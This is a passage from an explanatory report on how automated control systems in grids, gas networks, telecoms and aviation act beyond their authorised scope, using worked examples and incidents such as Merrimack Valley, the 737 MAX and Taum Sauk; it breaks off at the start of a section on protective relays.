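# Automated control systems in power, telecommunications and transport: how they act beyond their authorised scope, and how they are kept within it

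## What automated control systems do and what counts as their authorised scope

Automated control systems are the computers, controllers and protective devices that run power grids, gas and water networks, telephone and data networks, railways, aircraft and a growing number of road vehicles. They measure what the equipment is doing and adjust it, usually without a person approving each step. A relay in a substation disconnects a damaged line before anyone in the control room sees an alarm. Routers send traffic around a cut cable, and a train's onboard computer applies the brakes when the driver exceeds the permitted speed.

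Engineers call most of this machinery operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office computing. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published by the US standards institute NIST in September 2023, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. According to the guide, OT is present in all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure. Routers and the software that configures them handle data instead of water or current, but they also act automatically on measurements and rules, and a mistake in them can cut off a country's telephones.

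Because these systems act on their own, someone has to decide in advance what they may do. A system's authorised scope is the set of actions it may take and the conditions, place, size, speed, duration and purpose allowed for each.

### The control loop

Most automatic controllers work in a loop with four parts. A sensor measures a physical property, such as pressure or voltage, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the target value set by an operator or another computer, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, circuit breaker or motor, applies that correction to the process, the part of the system that produces the output. The sensor then takes a new measurement, and the loop repeats.

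Take a station that feeds gas into a town's pipes at a setpoint of 4.0 bar. The sensor reads 3.8 bar, so the error is 0.2 bar. A simple controller opens the valve in proportion to the error, say by 50 percentage points for each bar, which here means 10 points beyond its resting position. As the pressure climbs to 3.95 bar the error shrinks to 0.05 and the extra opening to 2.5 points. A controller of this kind tends to settle a little short of the setpoint, since it needs some error to keep the valve open. Engineers therefore add a term that accumulates the error over time:

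correction = Kp × error + Ki × (sum of past errors)

Kp and Ki are constants that the engineer chooses when tuning the loop. The accumulated term keeps growing as long as any error remains, which closes the gap. If the sensor sticks at 3.8 bar, the term also keeps growing, and the controller opens the valve fully while the real pressure rises past 4 bar. This happens because the formula compares the target with the sensor's measurement and has no term for the actual state of the pipes.

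NIST distinguishes three ways of configuring a control system. In closed loop, the output feeds back into the input. In open loop, fixed settings determine the output without any check on the result, as with traffic lights on a timer. In manual mode, people control everything. Many installations only monitor. Their sensors report to a screen and are not connected to an actuator, and a person decides whether to act. The rest of this report relies more on a related distinction between advisory use, in which a computer suggests an action and a person decides whether to take it, and closed-loop use, in which the computer's output goes straight to the equipment.

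Operators supervise equipment spread over a region through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. Small computers at substations, pumping stations or trackside cabinets run the local control loops and report to a control centre, where an operator can change setpoints or issue commands. Water companies, gas pipelines, electricity networks and railways use these systems. Programmers roughly define a system's authorised scope in code when they specify what it monitors, what range of values is acceptable, and what response it starts when a value leaves that range.

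### Layers of automation, from milliseconds to hours

Control loops are often nested, with the outer loop supplying the setpoint for the inner one. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. The layers are clearest in the power grid.

The fastest control systems are protection systems, which automatically disconnect equipment within fractions of a second when a measurement crosses a threshold. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, the current surges, and a protective relay detects the surge in roughly one cycle of the alternating current, or 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz. The circuit breaker takes another two or three cycles to open, so the whole sequence takes less than a tenth of a second. This is too fast for a person to take part in the decision, so engineers set the thresholds months or years beforehand.

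Local controllers at the power stations, called turbine governors, act over the next few seconds. Grid frequency falls when consumers draw more power than generators supply, and the governors respond by raising output in a fixed proportion to the fall, known as droop. With a droop of 5 per cent on a 50 Hz grid, a fall of 2.5 Hz would raise a machine's output by its entire rated capacity, so a fall of 0.05 Hz raises it by 2 per cent of that capacity. Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency slightly off target. Automatic generation control, a program in the grid operator's control centre, corrects the remaining deviation. Every few seconds it calculates a single error from the frequency and the power flowing to and from neighbouring grids, then sends new setpoints to selected generators.

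Dispatch comes next. It is the repeated decision about how much each generator, battery or flexible load should produce or consume. The large US grid operators run it about every five minutes. An optimisation program uses the prices generators have offered to search for the cheapest schedule that meets forecast demand and stays within the limits of the lines. Human operators oversee the program, acting over minutes and hours. They take lines out of service for maintenance, call up reserves and override schedules that look wrong.

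A slower control layer directs a faster one by changing its setpoints, but it cannot stop the faster one from acting. For example, a relay will disconnect a generator even if the dispatch program has scheduled it to run. NIST describes how a failure can spread between layers. In its example, a failed microwave link leaves a transmission network without monitoring or control, which causes a large generating unit to go offline. A substation then loses power, and the imbalance cascades across the grid. Oil and gas production, refineries and water treatment may then stop because they lack electricity.

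Telecommunications networks have similar layers. Transmission equipment can switch to a reserve path within about 50 milliseconds of a cable break. Routers use routing protocols to exchange lists of the destinations they can reach, and recalculate paths over seconds, or over minutes when a change has to spread between companies' networks. Orchestration software, the layer above, turns an instruction such as "add capacity in this city" into configuration changes and installs them on hundreds or thousands of devices. Engineers in a network operations centre watch the results.

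On a railway with automatic train protection, the fast layer of control calculates braking distance. A train travelling at 160 km/h that can decelerate at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km to stop. When it is 500 metres from the end of its permitted path, its speed limit is about 95 km/h. The onboard computer continually recalculates this limit and brakes if the train exceeds it. Signalling equipment decides which stretch of track each train may enter, subject to interlocks, which are devices or rules that make an action impossible unless a stated condition holds. For example, interlocks prevent two trains from receiving conflicting routes through the same junction. Traffic controllers work at the level above signalling and plan the order of trains.

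In aircraft with electronic flight controls, computers convert the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces many times a second. On some types, the computers also limit how steeply the aircraft can bank. The autopilot makes less frequent corrections to hold height and heading along a route from the flight management computer. A driverless car carries nearly all its control layers on board. Its software identifies the objects around the car, plans a path and operates the steering and brakes. Remote staff can advise the car, but they are too far away to respond quickly enough to steer it out of danger.

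NIST says that human oversight and control are essential in most safety-critical operations, but also that automatic controllers are necessary where people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably. Both apply within the same power station. People therefore usually supervise the slow layers and control the fast ones in advance by writing thresholds and rules, which makes their control of the fast layers depend heavily on those rules.

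### Three boundaries that seldom coincide

The rules that define a system's authorised scope are spread across many documents. A battery's limits may appear in its connection agreement with the grid company, in the national grid code and in a settings file on the site. Trains receive their limits minute by minute, as a "movement authority" that sets how far they may travel. Developers of driverless cars specify an "operational design domain", which is the set of roads, speeds and weather the system is built for.

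A system has three boundaries. The first is its written permission, whatever form that takes. The second is its technical reach, meaning everything that its wiring, passwords and network connections make possible. The third is its designers' intention, which is often unwritten.

Suppose a telephone company permits a script to update the routers in one region at night. The script logs in with an account that works on every router in the country, because creating a separate account for each region was too much trouble. Its designers intended it for twelve specific routers and never tested it on more. The routers the script is permitted to update, those it can update and those it was designed to update are therefore three different sets, though nobody notices this on an ordinary night.

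Security engineers try to limit what a system can do to what it is authorised to do, an approach called least privilege. NIST recommends giving each user of an operational technology (OT) system only the privileges their function requires, and the same principle applies to a program's account. It is harder to apply when a device's owner does not know what the device can do, even if its written permissions are clear. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn that some OT products now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function, and that vendors may not disclose functions that make outside connections or modify standard engineering workflows. They advise owners to require disclosure of these details by contract and to retain the ability to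 turn such features off.

### Kinds of excess

A system can break the rule when its account lets it do more than its permission allows. For example, the script might run at noon or update a router in another region. Comparing the log with the permission will usually reveal the breach, if someone kept a log.

A system can also follow a rule and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the script updates only the region's routers, and only at night, but restarts them all at once, so that the region loses service, including emergency calls. The permission did not forbid simultaneous restarts. The company wanted newer software on a working network, but its instructions to the script covered only the software. Comparing the log with the permission would show no violation. An investigator has to compare the outcome with the purpose, which may exist only in the memory of the people who commissioned the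 work.

A script's effects can also reach further than anyone expected. For example, a script might change a single router, with permission and as intended, but the router then passes faulty route information to its neighbours, which pass it on until it reaches the whole national network. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the part of a system that one change, command or fault can affect. The script's permission specified which machines it could change, but did not limit which other machines those changes could affect.

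One event can combine all of these, but each needs a different remedy. Narrower credentials or an interlock would have kept the script out of the wrong region, but would not have prevented the simultaneous restarts. To prevent those, the company needed a better rule for the script, such as restarting one router at a time and checking after each restart. That rule would have done little to stop bad routes from spreading, because their spread depends on how the routers filter what they receive from one another.

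### Unauthorised, unexpected and unsafe

Whether an action was unauthorised depends on what the system was permitted to do, whether it was unexpected depends on what the people responsible had foreseen, and whether it was unsafe depends on its physical consequences. People often use these words interchangeably, and after an accident all three may well apply.

A router that sends calls through a distant city after a cable break may surprise the engineer on duty, but it has done what its protocol allows and harmed no one. A pump that runs for 31 minutes under a 30-minute limit has exceeded its authorised scope, probably with no effect. Actions that are authorised and foreseen but still dangerous are more troubling. For example, a relay that disconnects an overloaded line is following its settings. If the neighbouring lines are nearly full, the lost line's current shifts on to them and overloads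 them, and their relays disconnect them too. An organisation that looks only for rule breaches will find none in the resulting blackout.

This report does not cover operator errors or valid commands sent by intruders. In an operator error, someone might type a setpoint of 40 instead of 4.0, and the controller holds 40. In an intrusion in December 2015, attackers took over operators' workstations at Ukrainian electricity companies and used properly formed commands to open circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Both kinds of event can do great harm, but in neither does the automation depart from its instructions or apply them in a way its owners had not foreseen. The distinction is less clear when a sensible limit would have made the controller reject the command. A gas controller that accepts 40 bar for a town's pipes is missing an interlock, and its designers share the blame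 with the operator who typed the number.

### A worked example: the 20 MW battery

Batteries help hold grid frequency steady because they can deliver or absorb power almost at once. Suppose a grid company permits a battery's owner to deliver or absorb up to 20 MW, and to change the battery's output by up to 5 MW a minute, but only when grid frequency deviates by more than 0.05 Hz from its nominal value of 50 Hz. The battery's electronics could deliver 30 MW within a second. As is usual, the grid company intends the battery to discharge when frequency is low and charge when it is high.

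*Frequency falls to 49.93 Hz, and the battery raises its discharge to 15 MW over three minutes.* The deviation is 0.07 Hz, the output is below 20 MW, and the ramp rate is exactly 5 MW a minute, so the battery has acted as permitted and intended. Frequency then recovers to 49.96 Hz. The deviation is now only 0.04 Hz, so the battery may no longer deliver anything, but it may not reduce its output faster than 5 MW a minute either. It needs three minutes to reach zero at that rate, so it has to break one of the two limits. Presumably the condition was meant to govern when the battery starts and the ramp limit how it stops, but an engineer programming the controller will have to guess this.

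*At 49.90 Hz the battery jumps to 15 MW in one second.* The frequency and output are within the authorised scope, but the speed is equivalent to 900 MW a minute, 180 times the limit, so the action is unauthorised. The jump may have helped, since a grid short of power benefits from a quick response, but that does not excuse exceeding the limit. The grid company may have set the ramp limit because a sudden change disturbs the voltage on a weak local line, and the battery's controller does not measure conditions further along that line. A network engineer would have to assess the line to determine whether the jump was unsafe.

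*At 49.94 Hz the battery starts to charge, and reaches 20 MW after four minutes.* The deviation is 0.06 Hz, and the size and speed of the response are exactly at their limits, so the action meets every numerical condition in the permission. But the battery is taking power from a grid that has too little, which pushes the frequency further down. A sign error in the software could cause this, and so could a program that maximises stored energy ahead of an evening of high prices. The permission does not specify the direction of the response, so an auditor who checked only the figures would pass the action.

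Suppose a small island grid, where 2,000 MW of extra supply would raise the frequency by 1 Hz, has fifty batteries running identical software. At 49.92 Hz they all begin to discharge. One battery alone, at its full output of 20 MW, would raise the frequency by only 0.01 Hz, to 49.93 Hz, and would keep discharging because its trigger condition would still hold. Together, the fifty batteries add 250 MW a minute. After about 14 seconds they have added 60 MW and raised the frequency by 0.03 Hz, to 49.95 Hz, and the trigger condition stops holding for all of them at once. They reduce their output, the frequency falls, and they all start again. This happens even though no battery comes near its 20 MW limit, because the grid company gave all fifty a permission written for a single battery, which is too small to have much effect on the frequency that triggers it.

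The example has so far assumed that the controller's frequency reading is correct. If the battery's meter reads 49.94 Hz while the grid is actually at 49.99 Hz, the controller will treat a discharge as permitted when the actual frequency rules it out. The permission does not specify whose measurement counts, and real permissions often don't either.

### Where machine learning is in use in 2026

Every system described so far, except the driverless car, can run on conventional software, in which programmers write out all the rules. In machine learning, a program instead derives its behaviour from data. CISA and its partners further distinguish predictive models, which estimate a quantity or flag an anomaly, from large language models and AI agents. Large language models respond to instructions in ordinary language, usually with some randomness built in, so the same input can produce different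 outputs. AI agents, the newest of these systems, use such models to plan and take actions on their own. The agencies place predictive models mostly in the operational layers, from field devices up to the supervision of a whole site, and language models mostly in the business networks above them.

Forecasting is the most firmly established use of AI in the power sector. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that US utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned electricity company, has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting, one of several such partnerships listed in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. For grid operators, AI's role is advisory. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator,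 describes systems that can give control-room staff real-time insights and recommendations but leave the decisions to them. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers the largest US grid by customers served, is more cautious, describing experiments and a potential that will take time to realise.

Whether a forecast is advisory depends on how it is used. A demand forecast is advice when an operator reads it and decides whether to start another power station. When the dispatch program takes the same forecast as an input and sends out setpoints five minutes later, the forecast is part of a closed loop. Errors in the forecast then change the generators' output, even though nobody decided to give a learned model control.

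There is much less evidence of learned models that act directly on grid equipment. According to CISA and its partners, some modern programmable controllers run small, pre-trained models to detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. These uses fall within closed-loop control, but the agencies' survey mixes established uses with potential ones and does not count installations. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report from the IEEE's committee on relays (PSRC), includes one real-life application but lists the detection of high-impedance faults by neural networks as an emerging use. A learned model is attractive for this task because such faults, for example a fallen wire on dry ground, draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect.

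Much of the news about AI and the grid concerns research. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes the 278 projects that the US Department of Energy announced under its Genesis Mission in July 2026, several of them aimed at grid operations. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said at the launch event that models trained on voltages, power and frequency could complete studies for connecting new data centres in minutes instead of months or years. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, quotes an Argonne National Laboratory manager on a grid model that ran calculations in demonstration projects 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. Both figures come from the laboratories that built the models, and both concern planning and simulation, where an engineer can check the results before anything is built or switched.

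In transport, driverless cars already use learned systems for control. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has carried paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020, and its cars use learned models to recognise their surroundings. Train protection and airliner flight controls remain conventional. Mobile telephone companies use learned traffic forecasts to put radio cells into sleep mode during quiet hours. This is a closed loop, but the stakes are modest as long as the cells switch back on.

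Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. The accounts from Texas and PJM suggest a slower change, at least in control. The two views are compatible if "essential" means that a utility would struggle to plan its day without the forecasts, which can happen long before a model operates a breaker. Regulators have begun to take that dependence seriously in its own right. In *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, Walton (2026) reported in September that New York's regulators had audited AI use by the state's utilities and concluded that it creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

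Learned systems make authorised scope harder to establish, even where they only advise. A model may lose accuracy as conditions drift from its training data, so its behaviour changes even though its software and permissions have not. It may also be impossible to reconstruct afterwards why it produced a given output. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why", and without such a record nobody can check whether an action was authorised. The CISA guidance concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

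Most documented failures in these sectors involve conventional software rather than learned systems. Software following a fixed rule pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. The July 2022 outage at the Canadian operator Rogers began with a change to router configuration, and during the Iberian blackout of April 2025 ordinary protective devices disconnected generators as the voltage rose. Conventional systems have run nearly everything for decades, so they would account for most failures even if learned systems failed more often per hour of operation. They also leave records that investigators can read, which is why they provide the best-understood examples of how automated systems exceed their authorised scope.

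## Controllers that act on false measurements

A controller can follow its rule exactly and still do harm if its measurement is wrong. Investigators who test the controller afterwards may find no fault in it, as happened after the worst American gas accident of recent years.

### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On the afternoon of 13 September 2018, fires and explosions broke out within minutes of one another across Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts. They killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

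Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource, supplied the area through 14 regulator stations. Each station reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5 psi (12 inches of water column). Homes on a low-pressure system have no regulator of their own and take gas at the pressure of the street main, so each station had two regulators in series. The "worker" controlled the pressure, and the "monitor" would take over if the worker failed. Each regulator measured the pressure through a sensing line, a narrow pipe running back from the main.

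In 2016, two years before the accident, contractors laid a plastic main beside the old cast-iron one on South Union Street and connected the two. The sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station stayed connected to the iron main, which did no harm while both mains held the same pressure. A construction leader wrote in an e-mail that October that the lines would eventually have to be moved. Then the city delayed the work for more than a year because of paving, nearly all the project's staff changed, and nobody put the move into a work order.

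Shortly before 4 p.m. on the day of the accident, a crew closed the valves on a small bypass pipe between the mains and cut the pipe to take the iron main out of service. Half a mile away, pressure began to fall in the iron main and its sensing lines. According to the trade magazine ISHN, a drop of about 0.25 inches of water column was enough to make the regulators open further. The extra gas went into the plastic main, which had no sensing lines. The measured pressure kept falling while the pressure in the plastic main rose, until both regulators were fully open.

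NiSource's monitoring centre in Ohio recorded the rise at 3:57 and received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04. The controller on duty could see the pressures but could not operate the valves, and telephoned a technician at 4:06. At 4:30 a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard a large flow of gas, lowered the regulators' setpoints and isolated them. At 5:19 a fitter still measured 2.5 psi, about five times the normal pressure, in a nearby house. By 7:24 crews had closed all the valves needed to shut the system down.

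Tests showed that the regulators "functioned as designed", and the crew had followed its instructions. The NTSB blamed weak engineering management and a system that lacked adequate protection against overpressure. NiSource had warned staff in a 2015 internal notice that a regulator would open if its sensing line was broken or disrupted, and that this might cause a "catastrophic event". But the notice required specialists to be consulted only for excavation within 25 feet of a station, and this crew was working more than 2,000 feet away.

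### Why the valve ends fully open

An integral controller, which uses only the accumulated error from the earlier gas-station example, shows why the valve could not settle partway. Its valve moves at a rate proportional to the current error:

rate of opening = K × (setpoint − reading)

Suppose the setpoint is 12 inches of water column, the valve is 30 per cent open, and K is 1, so the valve opens by one percentage point per second for each inch of error. With a working sensor, the valve opens more slowly as the pressure recovers and stops moving when the pressure reaches 12 inches.

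Now disconnect the sensor, so that the reading drops to zero and stays there. The error is 12 inches whatever the valve does, so it opens by 12 points per second and covers the remaining 70 points in about six seconds. If the reading merely stuck at 11.75 inches, the valve would take 280 seconds. In general, with a constant error e and a starting position v₀, the time to full opening is

t = (100 − v₀) / (K × e)

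In normal operation, the valve's movement removes the error that drives it. After disconnection it no longer does, so any error above zero moves the valve to its mechanical stop in a finite time. A smaller K makes the valve slower, which may give someone time to notice, but the valve still ends up at the stop.

Which way the controller moves the valve depends on how the sensor fails. A reading stuck above the setpoint would close the valve, and one stuck exactly at the setpoint would hold it in place while demand changed. A sensing line that loses its gas supply reads low, which is the dangerous direction for a pressure regulator. Gas regulators are usually mechanical, with a diaphragm and a spring instead of a program, and may not follow this formula exactly, but a reading near zero still opens the valve fully.

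The equation also provides a check. Opening a valve from 30 to 90 per cent should raise the pressure. If the reading stays the same or falls, either the pipe has burst or the sensor no longer measures the pipe that the valve feeds. The valve should not keep opening in either case, but the formula opens it just as it would to meet high demand on a cold evening.

### The 737 MAX and the limit that started afresh

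Engineers often limit what a controller can do in case its input is wrong. Boeing did so on the 737 MAX, but the limit failed because it applied to each action and not to their combined effect.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it unstable in some rare flight conditions, as the pilot and writer Albright (2019) explains. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

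Most reports say Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Bellamy (2019), citing the Indonesian accident report, writes that Boeing extended the function to lower speeds during development and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing classed an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and required less analysis. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, this classification meant that Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or consider repeated false activations, and that relying on one sensor met all the certification requirements.

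The classification rested on the assumption that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds, which Boeing took from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took a little over nine seconds. If a pilot responded after three seconds, the stabiliser would have moved only about 0.8 degrees. The assessment, which AirInsight quotes from the Indonesian report, was that a crew could hold each activation with the control column alone and then trim it out, but this covered only a single activation.

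On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The sensor read too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots trimmed it back up with switches on the control column. This interrupted MCAS, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could apply up to another 2.5 degrees of nose-down trim.

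The arithmetic of the limit is short. If the nth activation moves the stabiliser by dₙ and the crew then moves it back by uₙ, the total displacement is

(d₁ − u₁) + (d₂ − u₂) + (d₃ − u₃) + …

Boeing limited each activation to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement but set no limit on the total. If a crew reversed only 2.0 degrees after each full activation, the stabiliser would end each cycle half a degree further from where it started. After five cycles it would have moved 2.5 degrees, as far as one full activation, and after ten cycles 5 degrees. A cumulative limit, measured from the stabiliser's position before the first activation, would have stopped this drift. Changing the limit per activation would only have changed how many cycles it took to drift the same distance.

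On flight 610 the system activated 24 times, according to human-factors slides presented by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute. At 2.5 degrees each, the activations would have moved the stabiliser 60 degrees, much further than it can travel, so the crew had clearly been reversing most of the movement. About 54 seconds before the crash the captain handed control to the first officer, whose nose-up corrections were shorter. The force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed with 157 people on board after another false angle-of-attack reading.

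The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault and survived by cutting off power to the stabiliser motor, but their entries in the maintenance log left out this procedure. A warning that should have shown a disagreement between the two sensors also did not work as intended. According to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), pilots therefore could not report the disagreement, and mechanics had nothing to direct them to the miscalibrated sensor.

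Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. In November 2020 the FAA allowed it to fly again once owners had installed new software and made other changes. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than a few degrees. It acts only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots and a working alert that warns them when the sensors disagree. The sensor comparison is the only change to MCAS that deals with the false measurement itself, while the others limit the harm if a false reading gets through.

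### Voting among sensors

The usual remedy for a false reading is to compare sensors. With two sensors, a controller can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is right. That is enough for MCAS, which can be switched off when the sensors disagree because the aircraft can fly safely without it. A function that has to keep running needs at least three sensors, so that the controller can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two.

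For a continuous measurement, designers often take the middle value. If three pressure sensors read 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 bar, the middle value is 4.1, and it would still be 4.1 if the third sensor read 900. The average is 5.7, so averaging lets one bad sensor pull the result as far as it likes. For a shutdown, the sensors vote yes or no. Suppose each one independently fails to respond to one real danger in a hundred, and raises a false alarm on one safe occasion in a hundred:

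| Rule for shutting down | Real dangers missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, a designer has to choose between reducing missed dangers and reducing false shutdowns. Operators find false shutdowns irritating and expensive, so there is a steady temptation to require both sensors to agree before shutting down, which gives worse protection than a single sensor. Three sensors reduce both missed dangers and false shutdowns by a factor of more than thirty. But every percentage in the table holds only if the sensors fail independently.

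### Sensors that share a fault

The two regulators at Winthrop Avenue had separate sensing lines, but they failed together because both lines ran to the same abandoned main. Even twenty lines to that main would have given matching false readings, and any voting rule would have accepted them. Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason.

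Federal rules addressed only part of this danger. They required that no single incident, "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle", should disable both the pressure regulator and its backup, and the NTSB found that the station complied. But both devices measured pressure in the same pipe, so both acted on the same false reading. This type of failure was known 41 years before Merrimack Valley. In El Paso in 1977, a gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main with the sensing lines still attached and overpressured more than 750 customer lines. The NTSB concluded that a formal study of how each part could fail would have caught the problem. It recommended that the federal pipeline agency require overpressure protection that no single operator error or equipment failure could defeat.

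The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir when demand was low and let it run back through turbines when demand was high. The upper reservoir had no spillway, so it would overflow unless the pumps stopped in time. The station had three level sensors and a separate backup system, but no reliable measurement of the water level. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul investigated the reservoir's collapse for the US energy regulator, FERC, in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006).

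In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and replaced the instruments. To avoid drilling through the new liner, its engineers used cables fixed only at the top and bottom of the reservoir to hold the pipe that housed all three pressure sensors. The control system averaged the sensors' readings. Currents from the pumps gradually bent the pipe sideways and drew the sensors upwards. These sensors measure the weight of the water above them, so they indicate a lower water level when they rise.

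Staff noticed the error in September 2005, when the display showed 1,596 feet above sea level and two of them drove up to find the water within four inches of the top of the wall. One sensor was reading a foot higher than the other two, so they removed it from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result. The figures in their e-mail are rough, but they seem to have discarded the reading closest to the level they had just seen. A majority vote would also have discarded it, because the other two sensors agreed. In October, after seeing that the pipe had moved, they lowered the shutdown settings by two feet, which would have covered a fixed error of that size, but the error kept growing.

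On the evening of 13 December both pumps ran for 12 minutes without any change in the indicated level, although the water should have risen about two feet. Hendron and colleagues judged that the sensors were most likely rising as fast as the water. At 5:15 the next morning an operator stopped the last pump at an indicated 1,593.7 feet, just below the automatic shutdown level of 1,594 feet. The investigators estimated that the water had reached up to about 1,597.7 feet. The lowest part of the wall stood at 1,597.0 feet. With an error of four feet, the automatic shutdown would not have occurred until the true level was about 1,598 feet, well after the overflow began.

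The backup consisted of two probes that should have stopped the pumps when water touched them. It shared neither the pipe nor the sensors, so it was independent in the sense used in the table, but it failed for separate reasons. Someone had set the upper probe at about 1,597.7 feet, higher than the tops of 33 of the wall's panels. In December 2004 the operator had also changed the logic so that the pumps would stop only if both probes were wet, rather than either one, and only after a 60-second delay. A later e-mail mentions a wish to avoid nuisance shutdowns from waves. The lower probe, at about 1,597.4 feet, may have got wet that morning. Under the original rule it might have stopped the last pump, though water would already have been running over the lowest panels.

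The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's home and injured his three children, according to ENR's *Equipment Failure Possible Cause of Missouri Dam Breach*. The Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Taum Sauk P-2277* reports that FERC fined the company $15 million. In a report quoted by Water Power Magazine, the staff of Missouri's utility regulator called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable.

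A pressure gauge in the power station, at the bottom of the pipe from the reservoir, could have exposed the error. The operators did not use it to control the pumps because it was less precise than the reservoir sensors and moving water distorted its reading. But in early 2005 it had agreed closely with those sensors when the water was still, and on the morning before the collapse it read 4.2 feet higher than they did. It was more useful than a fourth sensor in the same pipe as the reservoir sensors would have been, because it was in a different place and mounted differently. The comparison would have helped only if somebody had made it each day or programmed the controller to make it.

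### A fault inside the computer

Good sensors and sound voting do not protect a controller if the data goes wrong after it arrives. This may have happened on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigators, BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably occurred while control was switching between the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

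AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that JetBlue traced the movement to one of these computers and replaced it. Airbus identified the ELAC software's design as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November it told airlines to act, and European and American regulators made the instructions compulsory the same day. Airbus said intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depend on. Press reports put the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000, most of which needed only an earlier version of the software. US airlines avoided major disruption, according to the title of FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

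The recall was so large because a software weakness, unlike a badly calibrated sensor on one aircraft, exists in every computer that runs the program. That includes the backup computer on the same aircraft if it has the same version. Redundant computers still help when only one of them receives corrupted data, provided that the others detect the error and take over cleanly.

Nobody has established that this is what went wrong on the JetBlue flight. In its account, reproduced on the independent search site NTSB Reports as *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), the NTSB describes the software only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. Investigators have sent other components to their manufacturers for testing. As of late August 2026, the investigation remained open, with no finding of probable cause.

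## Protective devices that save equipment and endanger the grid

A protective relay can measure correctly, act as its owner intended and still do harm, unlike the gas regulators in the Merrimack Valley and the flight-control software of the 737 MAX, which acted on false measurements. The relay disconnects a machine before high voltage can damage it, but losing that machine may raise the voltage at neighbouring machines. Relays that worked as set helped to spread the North American blackout of 2003 and the British power cut of 2019. In April 2025 disconnections of this kind, some in breach of the rules, left Spain and Portugal without electricity.

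### Threshold, delay and measuring point

An overvoltage relay disconnects equipment when the voltage stays above a threshold for longer than a set delay. Engineers often express the threshold "per unit", as a multiple of the nominal voltage, so 1.1 per unit on a 400 kV grid is 440 kV.

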